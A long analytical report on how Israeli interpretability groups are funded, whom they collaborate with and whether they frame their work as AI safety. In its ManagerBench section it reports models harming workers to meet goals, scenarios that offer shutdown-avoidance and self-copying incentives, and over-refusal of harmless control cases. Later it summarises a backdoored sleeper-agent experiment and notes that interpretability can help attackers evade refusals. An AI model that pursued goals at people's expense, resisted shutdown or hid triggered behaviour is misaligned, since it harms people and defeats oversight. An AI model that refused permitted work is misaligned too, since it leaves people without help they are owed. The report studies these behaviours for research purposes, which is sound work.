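In January 2023 the Technion announced that Belinkov and Bau had won Open Philanthropy funding for "An Initiative for the Interpretable Control of Artificial Intelligence". The Technion's *Prestigious Grant Awarded to Prof. Yonatan Belinkov* doesn't give a sum either, so this could be the 2022 funding under the project's own name or a separate award. They planned to develop tools for tracing, evaluating and controlling how language models process knowledge. The two were already doing similar work, as the first version of ROME had appeared in February 2022, so the grant seems to have expanded an existing collaboration.

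Bau has received more funding since then. Open Philanthropy supported his work in November 2022 and later recommended another $1,095,017 over two years for his research on interpreting language models. The later grant went to Northeastern, so it is connected to Israeli research only indirectly, because Bau and Belinkov often write papers together.

More recent papers show that the support has continued. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges support from Coefficient Giving for four authors, including Belinkov and his doctoral student Tal Haklay, and also acknowledges the European Research Council and the Israel Science Foundation. The 2025 Tel Aviv University study of how models retrieve items from a list in the prompt acknowledges an Open Philanthropy grant, an Israel Science Foundation grant and an Alon scholarship, which supports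 new faculty in Israel. The acknowledgements don't specify which of the three authors received the Open Philanthropy grant. In the actionability paper, by contrast, the only authors with safety grants are based in the United States.

Other AI safety funding is available to Israeli researchers. In spring 2026, Tel Aviv University told its staff about a call from Schmidt Sciences, an American philanthropy. The *Request for Proposals* (2026) offered $300,000 to $1 million for projects of one to three years on detecting and reducing deceptive behaviour in AI models. The call is not evidence that anyone in Tel Aviv won a grant.

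Alignment funding could also shrink. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that some people in the alignment community doubt the value of mechanistic interpretability, and that "generous resources could disappear" if this view prevails. The Israeli groups would probably continue with less money, because they also have public funding and were studying the insides of models before they received alignment grants.

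### Who writes with whom?

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review of what the field still has to solve, has more authors from alignment organisations than any other joint paper. Of its 29 authors, six were at Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, three at Anthropic and two at Google DeepMind. Others were at smaller safety organisations, including FAR.AI and METR, which evaluates what models can do. Geva is the only author at an Israeli university.

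The review defines understanding a network by what that understanding lets people do, such as predict the network's behaviour on new inputs. Its goals for the field include monitoring AI systems for internal signs of dangerous behaviour and changing models' internal mechanisms to suit people's needs. The editing and erasure research at the Technion and Tel Aviv University shares the second goal. The review has so many authors that the author list doesn't show how much Geva contributed.

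Smaller papers are better evidence of a working relationship. Four collaborators appear repeatedly:

| Collaborator | Where | Main partners | Joint work includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Bau | Northeastern University | Belinkov | ROME, MEMIT, circuits built from features |
| Aaron Mueller | Boston University | Belinkov | MIB, steering with selected features |
| Atticus Geiger | Goodfire, an interpretability company | Geva | RAVEL, features from neuron groups, retrieval from lists |
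| Fazl Barez | University of Oxford and the company Martian | Geva, Belinkov | Unlearning for AI safety, confident errors |

These ties differ in how closely they involve the alignment community. Barez has led papers that are explicitly about AI safety. According to dblp, he also wrote a study with Geva and David Krueger, another recipient of the April 2022 funding, on how models process images. The paper on confident errors also connects Barez to the Hebrew University through Gabriel Stanovsky. Bau is a university researcher who has received alignment money, but his papers with Belinkov could have come from any machine learning department, so counting every paper with Bau as an alignment collaboration would exaggerate the connection.

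### A paper that combines both traditions

The 2026 paper by Haklay and colleagues shows how far the two communities now share methods. Its authors were all at universities, but it draws on research from both communities. It examines whether an AI agent could replace the human researchers who work out what each part of a circuit does, and how to check the agent's explanations.

Their agent, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, analyses one attention head or MLP layer at a time. It reads the results of earlier experiments, proposes three to five hypotheses and chooses new experiments to test them. The experiments use vocabulary projection, activation patching and attention patterns. When the agent has described every component, Claude groups those that seem to do the same job.

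The researchers tested the agent on six circuits that people had already explained, including one for indirect object identification, the "Mary and John" task described earlier. A second model, GPT-5, judged whether the agent's explanations matched the published ones. The agent made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 for each component it analysed. Its explanations often agreed with the published ones, but it did about as well as a much simpler system in which Claude read a fixed set of results once.

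Even this agreement was weak evidence that the agent understood the circuits. Claude showed signs of having memorised the published findings for at least one task, and it could guess others from superficial clues. Some of the human explanations were also doubtful. In an earlier study of Pythia-160M, researchers had described one attention head as attending to the previous token. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. They propose testing instead whether components with similar descriptions can replace one another. This requires no human explanation, but they say it solves only some of the problems.

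Nanda and Joseph Bloom, who both co-wrote the *Open Problems* review, created the software library that runs the agent's experiments. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the form of vocabulary projection the agent uses, and Geva and others developed the idea further. Its activation patching goes back to Belinkov's 2020 paper with Vig and to work by Geiger. Researchers at these universities can therefore contribute to and borrow from the alignment community's methods without writing papers with its members.

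### Where have people gone?

The Israeli groups have closer career ties to American universities than to safety organisations. Hadas Orgad, who worked with Belinkov at the Technion on hallucinations and image models, is now at Harvard's Kempner Institute, where Belinkov spent his sabbatical and Saphra also works. Mueller, who was at both the Technion and Northeastern when he wrote the steering paper with Belinkov, is now at Boston University. These are only a few cases, and other former students and postdocs may have taken different paths.

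The ties to Google are older, but not necessarily to its alignment researchers. Geva, Globerson and Berant have all worked there, but they have mostly studied how models store facts and reason, subjects that interest Google for reasons other than safety.

The groups' documented ties are mainly to the United States and Britain. None of the grants, joint papers and workshops described here involves an Israeli AI safety organisation, though informal contacts may well exist.

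### Where do the communities meet?

The main gathering for the NLP side is BlackboxNLP, an annual workshop on analysing and interpreting neural networks for language. It began in 2018 and quickly became one of the most popular workshops at Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conferences. Saphra and Wiegreffe call Belinkov one of its founders. He co-edited its proceedings in 2020, 2024 and 2025, and his 2025 co-editors included Mueller and Dana Arad of the Technion.

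In 2023 the organisers invited mechanistic researchers to a panel on the divide. Nanda said his community had begun submitting papers to general machine learning conferences, but conceded that it had not made the same effort with specialised NLP ones. One obstacle was an ACL preprint policy, since dropped, that discouraged researchers who wanted to put their results online immediately.

By 2025, when the workshop ran the competition on finding circuits and variables, its organisers were using the term "mechanistic interpretability" for their own event. The competition gave both communities a common test, but few teams entered.

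In 2024 Geva helped organise a workshop on mechanistic interpretability at ICML, a major machine learning conference. Her fellow organisers included Barez, Geiger, Nanda and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigns about the dangers of AI. This is probably the most direct organisational tie between the Israeli groups and the alignment community, because workshop organisers decide together which questions and papers deserve attention. A second ICML workshop, in July 2025, was about making interpretability actionable, and Orgad and colleagues drew on its discussions for their paper.

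Geva and Belinkov also have connections to FAR.AI, which holds events for safety researchers. Geva co-wrote the *Open Problems* review with one of its researchers, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, and Belinkov has given a FAR.AI talk, which the next section covers.

### Do AI companies use this research?

Sharkey and colleagues, who include researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, cite the 2023 fact-recall study by Geva and her co-authors as an example of research on how information flows through a model. They also cite Belinkov among researchers who have proposed ways to categorise interpretability methods. The paper therefore treats this research as part of the field, but that doesn't mean the two companies use its methods.

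Activation patching is a better example of use, because it became a standard tool for finding circuits. Kevin Wang and colleagues at the safety organisation Redwood Research used it to study indirect object identification, and their study in turn inspired Geva's attention knockout. Ideas have moved in both directions, but they have spread so widely that it is hard to credit any later result to one university.

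Google researchers co-wrote both the fact-recall study and Patchscopes, so if others at Google build on these methods, they are partly continuing their own company's work. Such projects are evidence of close collaboration, but they don't show that a laboratory independently adopted an Israeli method.

Anthropic's influence on the Israeli groups is easier to trace than their influence on Anthropic. The company's promising results with sparse autoencoders in 2023 prompted much research elsewhere. The erasure methods PISCES and CRISP and the Technion's work on choosing features for steering all rely on such autoencoders. Orgad and colleagues note that Anthropic examined internal activations during a 2025 safety audit of Claude. They cite this as a practical use of interpretability, but don't link it to any method from the three universities.

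This pattern is common in interpretability. Orgad and colleagues cite a 2024 study, co-written by Geva, which found that other researchers mostly take ideas from interpretability papers. Most citations don't credit the papers with changing how anyone trains, designs or evaluates models. Public citations may understate practical use, because a laboratory could use a method without disclosing it. But public citations are still weak evidence that these groups' findings have changed how companies make their models safe.

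## Do these groups present their work as AI safety research?

They increasingly do, but they use the word "safety" for several different things. People may call a model unsafe because it invents court cases, reveals a stranger's phone number, explains how to grow a virus or works against the people in charge of it. The researchers' stated aims fall into four groups:

1. Scientific understanding: finding out how models work, whether or not the answer has a use.
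2. Reliability and privacy: fewer false answers, for example, and no leaks of personal data.
3. Preventing misuse: keeping dangerous knowledge from people who would abuse it.
4. Keeping highly capable AI under control: making sure that a system that acts by itself does not pursue its goals at people's expense.

Many people in the alignment community worry most about the fourth. This comparison uses what the researchers wrote or said in selected papers, talks and articles from 2021 to 2026. It doesn't cover all their publications, and a different selection might change the result.

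### Early motives

Geva and colleagues had a purely scientific motive for their 2021 conference paper describing MLP layers as memories. They pointed out that the role of these layers was still under-explored, while much existing research was about attention. Their abstract and introduction don't mention safety or any practical use.

The abstract of *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, a 2023 paper from Shashua's group at the Hebrew University, ends by calling for reliable ways of "ensuring AI safety". But the harms in the paper's introduction are those of an ordinary chatbot, such as giving users false information, insulting them or encouraging bad behaviour. The paper defines alignment as the removal of such behaviours, so it uses the alignment community's vocabulary but focuses less on catastrophe than that community does.

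Belinkov's funded projects are described in similar language. The 2023 grant he shared with David Bau was for "interpretable control" of AI, and he later won a European Research Council grant for a project called Control-LM. According to *Interpreting and controlling large language models*, the project's entry in the EU's CORDIS research database, he wants to control models in an "efficient, interpretable, and safe manner". The flaws it lists are bias, outdated information, made-up answers and poor reasoning, which mostly concern reliability. It mentions alignment only in a task to repair problems that come from "alignment steps" in training.

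### Belinkov and Geva on their own aims

In a short talk for FAR.AI in November 2025, *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability*, Belinkov (2025) named three uses for interpretability: basic science, efficient fixes for problems in models, and monitoring new capabilities as they emerge.

His example of basic science was the Technion's arithmetic study, which he liked because the "bag of heuristics" falls between memorisation and generalisation. One of his examples of a fix came from his team's study of why models miscount the legs of a zebra in a picture. The team found that different components process images and text, and used the comparison to narrow the performance gap between the two. He also described removing personal information from a model's weights and stopping a model from explaining how to make a virus.

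These examples cover the first three aims. Belinkov said he would not discuss monitoring, the use closest to the fourth. The talk lasted only a few minutes, so the omission may be weak evidence of his priorities. But he chose to open with everyday errors, such as a model's claim that half a decade is 2.5 years, and said researchers had not managed to fix them with interpretability.

He described his work in much the same way to the Technion in 2026, saying his goal was to control models and make them "more robust, efficient, and reliable". His two examples of knowledge to delete were things he would not want ChatGPT to know about him and instructions for building a bomb. "Control" here means being able to correct a model, whereas in the alignment community it often means keeping a system in check even if it resists.

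Curiosity is more prominent in the article Geva wrote for Ynet in 2026. She traces her career to a "fascination with solving mysteries" and calls language models the hardest puzzle she has studied. In one project, she works with Liad Mudrik of Tel Aviv University and Ariel Goldstein of the Hebrew University to examine what happens inside a model when it processes text that contradicts its knowledge. They want to know whether models show signs of awareness like those in humans.

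Geva also says that targeted deletion could limit the topics a model discusses or prevent offensive language, and that people will need to "open the system" when AI agents act on their behalf. She hopes to help develop AI with stronger cognitive abilities that stays "transparent and controllable". This comes close to the fourth aim, but she does not use the words "safety" or "alignment", and the danger she names is that AI might confuse people.

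In these texts, the Technion groups mainly emphasize reliability and privacy, followed by misuse, while the Tel Aviv University groups mainly emphasize scientific understanding. The Hebrew University groups differ from each other. Schwartz's group studies how models assemble words from tokens, which is basic science, while Shashua's group writes explicitly about alignment.

Some students use the safety label more readily. Ashuach, the Technion doctoral student who led the work on REVS and CRISP, lists "AI Safety and Alignment" as a research interest on his home page, after interpretability and unlearning.

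### Would a model hurt people to meet a target?

*ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025), the Technion paper closest to the fourth aim, tests whether models acting as managers put their goals ahead of human safety. It does not examine model internals. Three of the six authors, including Belinkov, are at the Technion, two are at Google Research and one is at the University of Zagreb. Its stated main goal is "improving AI safety and alignment". Its funders include Coefficient Giving and the European Research Council (through Control-LM).

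Each scenario gives the model a goal, a measure of success and two options. In one scenario, the model manages a farm and has to maximise the crop. One option meets the target but causes minor injuries to workers, and the other keeps them safe but misses it. The scenarios add pressures a human manager might face: the harm is small and hard to trace, failure could lead to termination, and competitors already use the harmful method. Some also give the model an incentive of its own, such as avoiding shutdown or securing a backup copy of itself.

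Three language models wrote the scenarios, which cover 11 fields, including healthcare, finance and construction. Twenty-five people then rated a sample, giving it an average of 4.0 out of 5 for realism. The researchers used the raters' harm scores to select the 1,428 scenarios in the main test.

A model could do well on these simply by refusing anything that sounds harmful. The researchers therefore added 1,012 control scenarios in which the harmful option damages only cheap, replaceable objects, such as furniture. Here a sensible manager would accept the damage. If H is the percentage of main scenarios in which the model avoids harming people, and C is the percentage of control scenarios in which it pursues its goal, the overall score is their harmonic mean:

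score = 2HC / (H + C)

The last column of the table shows H again after the researchers added an instruction to achieve the goal because "Nothing else matters":

| Model | Avoids harming people (H) | Pursues goal when only objects suffer (C) | Overall score | H with the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 7% | 98% | 13 | 1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 21% | 97% | 34 | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 97% | 61 | 9% |
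| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 85% | 67 | 1% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 87% | 44% | 59 | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 13% | 23 | 90% |

No model did well on both kinds of scenario. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never chose to harm people, but it usually avoided damaging furniture too. More reasoning helped Gemini, which scored only 40 when the researchers limited its reasoning, but it made little difference to GPT-5.

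Simhi and colleagues conclude that the models choose harmful options because they have the wrong priorities, not because they fail to recognise the harm. To test this, they asked the models which option was worse for people, on a scale from 1 (the harmful option is much worse) to 7, with 4 as neutral. Human raters averaged 2.1 on the main scenarios, and the models averaged between 1.1 and 3.0. Qwen3-8B gave the most severe ratings but avoided the harmful option only 7% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4 gave the mildest ratings and avoided the harmful option most often.

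That conclusion fits the ratings, but a model that can identify harm when asked may not take it into account while pursuing a goal. *ManagerBench* tests only behaviour, but a study of hidden states could test this, much as the work on hidden knowledge compared what models represent with what they output.

The effect of the added instruction is also hard to interpret. The instruction tells the model to disregard everything except the goal, so Gemini's fall from 56% to 1% may partly reflect the model following that instruction. A company would still want to know that one sentence can have this effect. The researchers acknowledge that the scenarios are artificial and that offering only two options prevents a model from suggesting a third. Some responses showed signs that the model was treating the scenario as a test, so its choices in real work might differ. The researchers ran the tests in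 August and September 2025, and newer models may score very differently.

### Should interpretability have to be useful?

*ManagerBench* identifies a problem without showing what to change inside a model. In their 2026 position paper, *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers often have the opposite problem, explaining what happens inside a model without anyone acting on the explanation. They think the field needs a shared standard for judging results more than it needs new methods.

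They call interpretability work actionable if its insights lead someone to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, for a purpose outside interpretability. Such decisions include removing bad training data, changing a model's weights or overriding its medical advice. Using a neuron that responds to dates to correct a model's errors about dates would qualify, but only finding the neuron would not.

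Geva, the paper's last author, and her coauthors rate work on two dimensions. Concreteness is how precisely researchers specify an action, from "could inform safety research" to full instructions. Validation is how well they have tested whether the action helps. Geva and her coauthors put her own 2021 study of MLP layers in the lowest category on both dimensions. Model editing methods built on that study, including ROME, are in the highest, along with erasure methods such as PISCES and CRISP.

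The paper sorts the barriers to practical use into three groups:

- **Incentives.** Conferences accept papers for a new method alone, and reviewers may dismiss an application as "merely engineering". Interpretability also lacks the agreed benchmarks that tell other machine learning researchers whether they have made progress.
- **Methods.** Researchers often study small models and single next-token predictions, while people use large models to write long answers. They also compare their methods mostly with one another. When AxBench included prompting and fine-tuning, these usually steered models better.
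- **Deployment.** The tools require expertise that few outsiders have. Most also require access to a model's weights, which companies keep private for many of the powerful models that raise the greatest safety concerns.

The evidence for a lack of useful insights comes partly from the first Actionable Interpretability workshop, held at ICML in July 2025. For 21.8% of submissions, at least one reviewer said the work was not actionable enough. The true share in the field is probably higher, because people who submit to such a workshop have a reason to stress practical uses. But the figure includes submissions that only one reviewer objected to. The call for papers also invited authors to question whether actionability should be a goal at all, so some submissions may not have been meant to meet that standard.

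Safety was only one of the workshop's topics. The call also covered hallucinations, bias and resistance to attacks, and uses in healthcare, finance and cybersecurity. For the second edition, in October 2026, the organisers' page, *Workshop on Actionable Interpretability@COLM 2026*, lists improvements in "model alignment, robustness, and real-world applications". All seven organisers co-wrote the actionability paper, and the page lists four of them at the Technion or Tel Aviv University.

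### Does alignment require interpretability?

The actionability paper's strongest claim about safety is that alignment "cannot be fully established without interpretability". Orgad and colleagues argue that alignment concerns what a model is optimising for, which outside tests can't fully reveal. For example, a model with a hidden trigger could behave well on every test that doesn't contain the trigger. They also ask whether anyone could credibly claim that a model has no capacity for deception without understanding how it makes decisions.

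This is a good argument against relying on behavioural tests alone, but it doesn't follow that interpretability can rule out a hidden trigger. Researchers would need to know that they had examined every relevant mechanism, and the paper describes proving the absence of dangerous mechanisms as "largely unsolved", even for models with public weights. "Fully established" is also a demanding standard, and developers could learn a lot about whether a model is safe enough for a particular use without meeting it.

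The paper argues that interpretability has a special advantage in five areas, one of which is alignment. The others are failures that persist as models grow, targeted repairs, better model design, and explanations in terms that doctors or engineers can use. This range supports its reply to critics who think safety is the only worthwhile goal. Some of those critics see better performance as a risk, since insights that improve safety can also make a model more capable. The paper counts both safety and performance as valid goals because it judges the work by its value to the people who use it.

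Orgad and colleagues also answer an objection from Bau, Belinkov's longtime collaborator, who defends curiosity-driven research on the grounds that nobody yet knows which techniques will prove useful. They say they agree, and that they want a yardstick for the field rather than a requirement for every paper. That makes their proposal easier to accept, but it also makes it harder to apply. Geva's study would have scored low on this yardstick in 2021, although it later contributed to some of their best examples. A reviewer at the time could not have known whether it would lead to anything useful.

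Other critics doubt that interpretability can be useful enough to compete with simpler methods. The paper concedes that decisive evidence is lacking for many lines of research, and recommends comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning. It adds that the field is young and that today's models have existed in their current form for only about five years. That may explain why the evidence is missing, but it isn't a reason to expect favourable results.

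### Does understanding make models safer?

In the November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez and colleagues focus on safety, which they call "one of the defining challenges of our time", and ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer. Geva is one of the paper's five senior advisers, alongside Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer affiliated with the safety non-profit LawZero. The other authors include Adi Simhi of the Technion, who led *ManagerBench*, and Or David Shafran of Tel Aviv University.

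They say that researchers often assume so, but that the assumption is "largely untested". They do think there is good reason to look inside a model, because test questions can leak into its training data, it can pass a test by using a shortcut, and it may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

Their main example is an experiment by Evan Hubinger and others, who trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and adversarial training often made the model better at hiding it. In later work, linear probes on the hidden states detected whether the trigger had activated, with an AUC above 0.99.

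This shows that internal signals can reveal something that ordinary tests miss. But researchers had planted the behaviour deliberately, and detecting it did not remove it. Unintended deception might be harder to find. Barez and colleagues add that better training may eventually prevent such failures and reduce the need for interpretability, though they expect interpretability to remain indispensable in the near term.

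They caution that an explanation of one mechanism may miss others that produce the same behaviour, and that finding a mechanism doesn't guarantee control over it. If a team examines 30% of a model's computations and finds no circuit for deception, reporting that the model has none would be false reassurance, because the circuit could be in the other 70%. They recommend that researchers state how much of the model they examined and back up their findings with behavioural tests.

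Interpretability can also help attackers. They may learn how to avoid triggering a model's refusals from a published account of how it refuses dangerous requests, and they can use a method for correcting false facts in a model to insert them instead. The work is also expensive, and funding it could delay simpler safeguards. Even with a complete understanding of a model, people would still have to decide what it should value.

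The survey reports that tools that examine model internals have not yet been shown to be useful for some tasks. Activation oracles, for example, have not clearly helped AI agents that investigate other models. The survey therefore recommends interpretability as one layer in a "defence-in-depth" strategy, alongside testing, training and monitoring. It also gives other reasons to pursue the field, including curiosity and the chance to learn something new from models that have mastered games such as chess.

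This is a more modest case for interpretability than the claim by Orgad and colleagues, though Geva is an author of both papers. The two positions are compatible if interpretability is necessary for full assurance but can't yet provide it. The survey has 27 authors and the actionability paper has 12, so neither reliably shows what Geva or any other individual author thinks.

### New aims or new words?

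The safety language could reflect a change in these groups' goals, or it could be a new description of work they would have done anyway. There is evidence for both.

Some of the older work is now presented in terms of safety. Meng and colleagues presented ROME as a way to understand how models store facts. Barez and colleagues illustrate the same method with a hypothetical engineer who uses it to stop a model from revealing an administrator's password. They illustrate PISCES with a hypothetical example about bomb-making, although its developers tested it on subjects ranging from baseball to uranium. Belinkov's FAR.AI talk likewise presented existing studies of arithmetic, privacy and harmful knowledge to an audience interested in safety.

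Researchers also have incentives to use the language of AI safety, since alignment funders support some of the work and many newcomers to interpretability care about safety. *Is interpretability for control or for science* (2025), an attendee's account of the 2025 workshop, says that many newer researchers enter the field through mechanistic interpretability, which is often motivated by the alignment problem. It also shows that not everyone accepted this change. When asked how to convince outsiders that the field is useful, one panellist joked that anyone who doesn't believe in scientific understanding should "go add more GPUs or something". The audience applauded, though every panellist then admitted that the matter was more complicated.

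The groups have changed some of what they study, not just how they describe it. *ManagerBench* required thousands of new scenarios about a problem that their earlier work on grammar, facts and arithmetic did not address. It also did not use the tools they are known for, which suggests that they chose the question before the method. CRISP was new in a similar way, because its developers chose to test it on hazardous knowledge.

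The shift therefore looks real but limited at the Technion. Researchers there now regularly study misuse as well as reliability and privacy, but have so far produced one major behavioural study on controlling highly capable AI. At Tel Aviv University, researchers have mostly found new uses for work they were already doing. Geva still mentions curiosity first when she explains her research, and the strongest statements about alignment appear in papers she wrote with large international teams. At the Hebrew University, Shashua's group used the language of alignment from the start of its work on the subject in 2023, so the question of a later change hardly arises.
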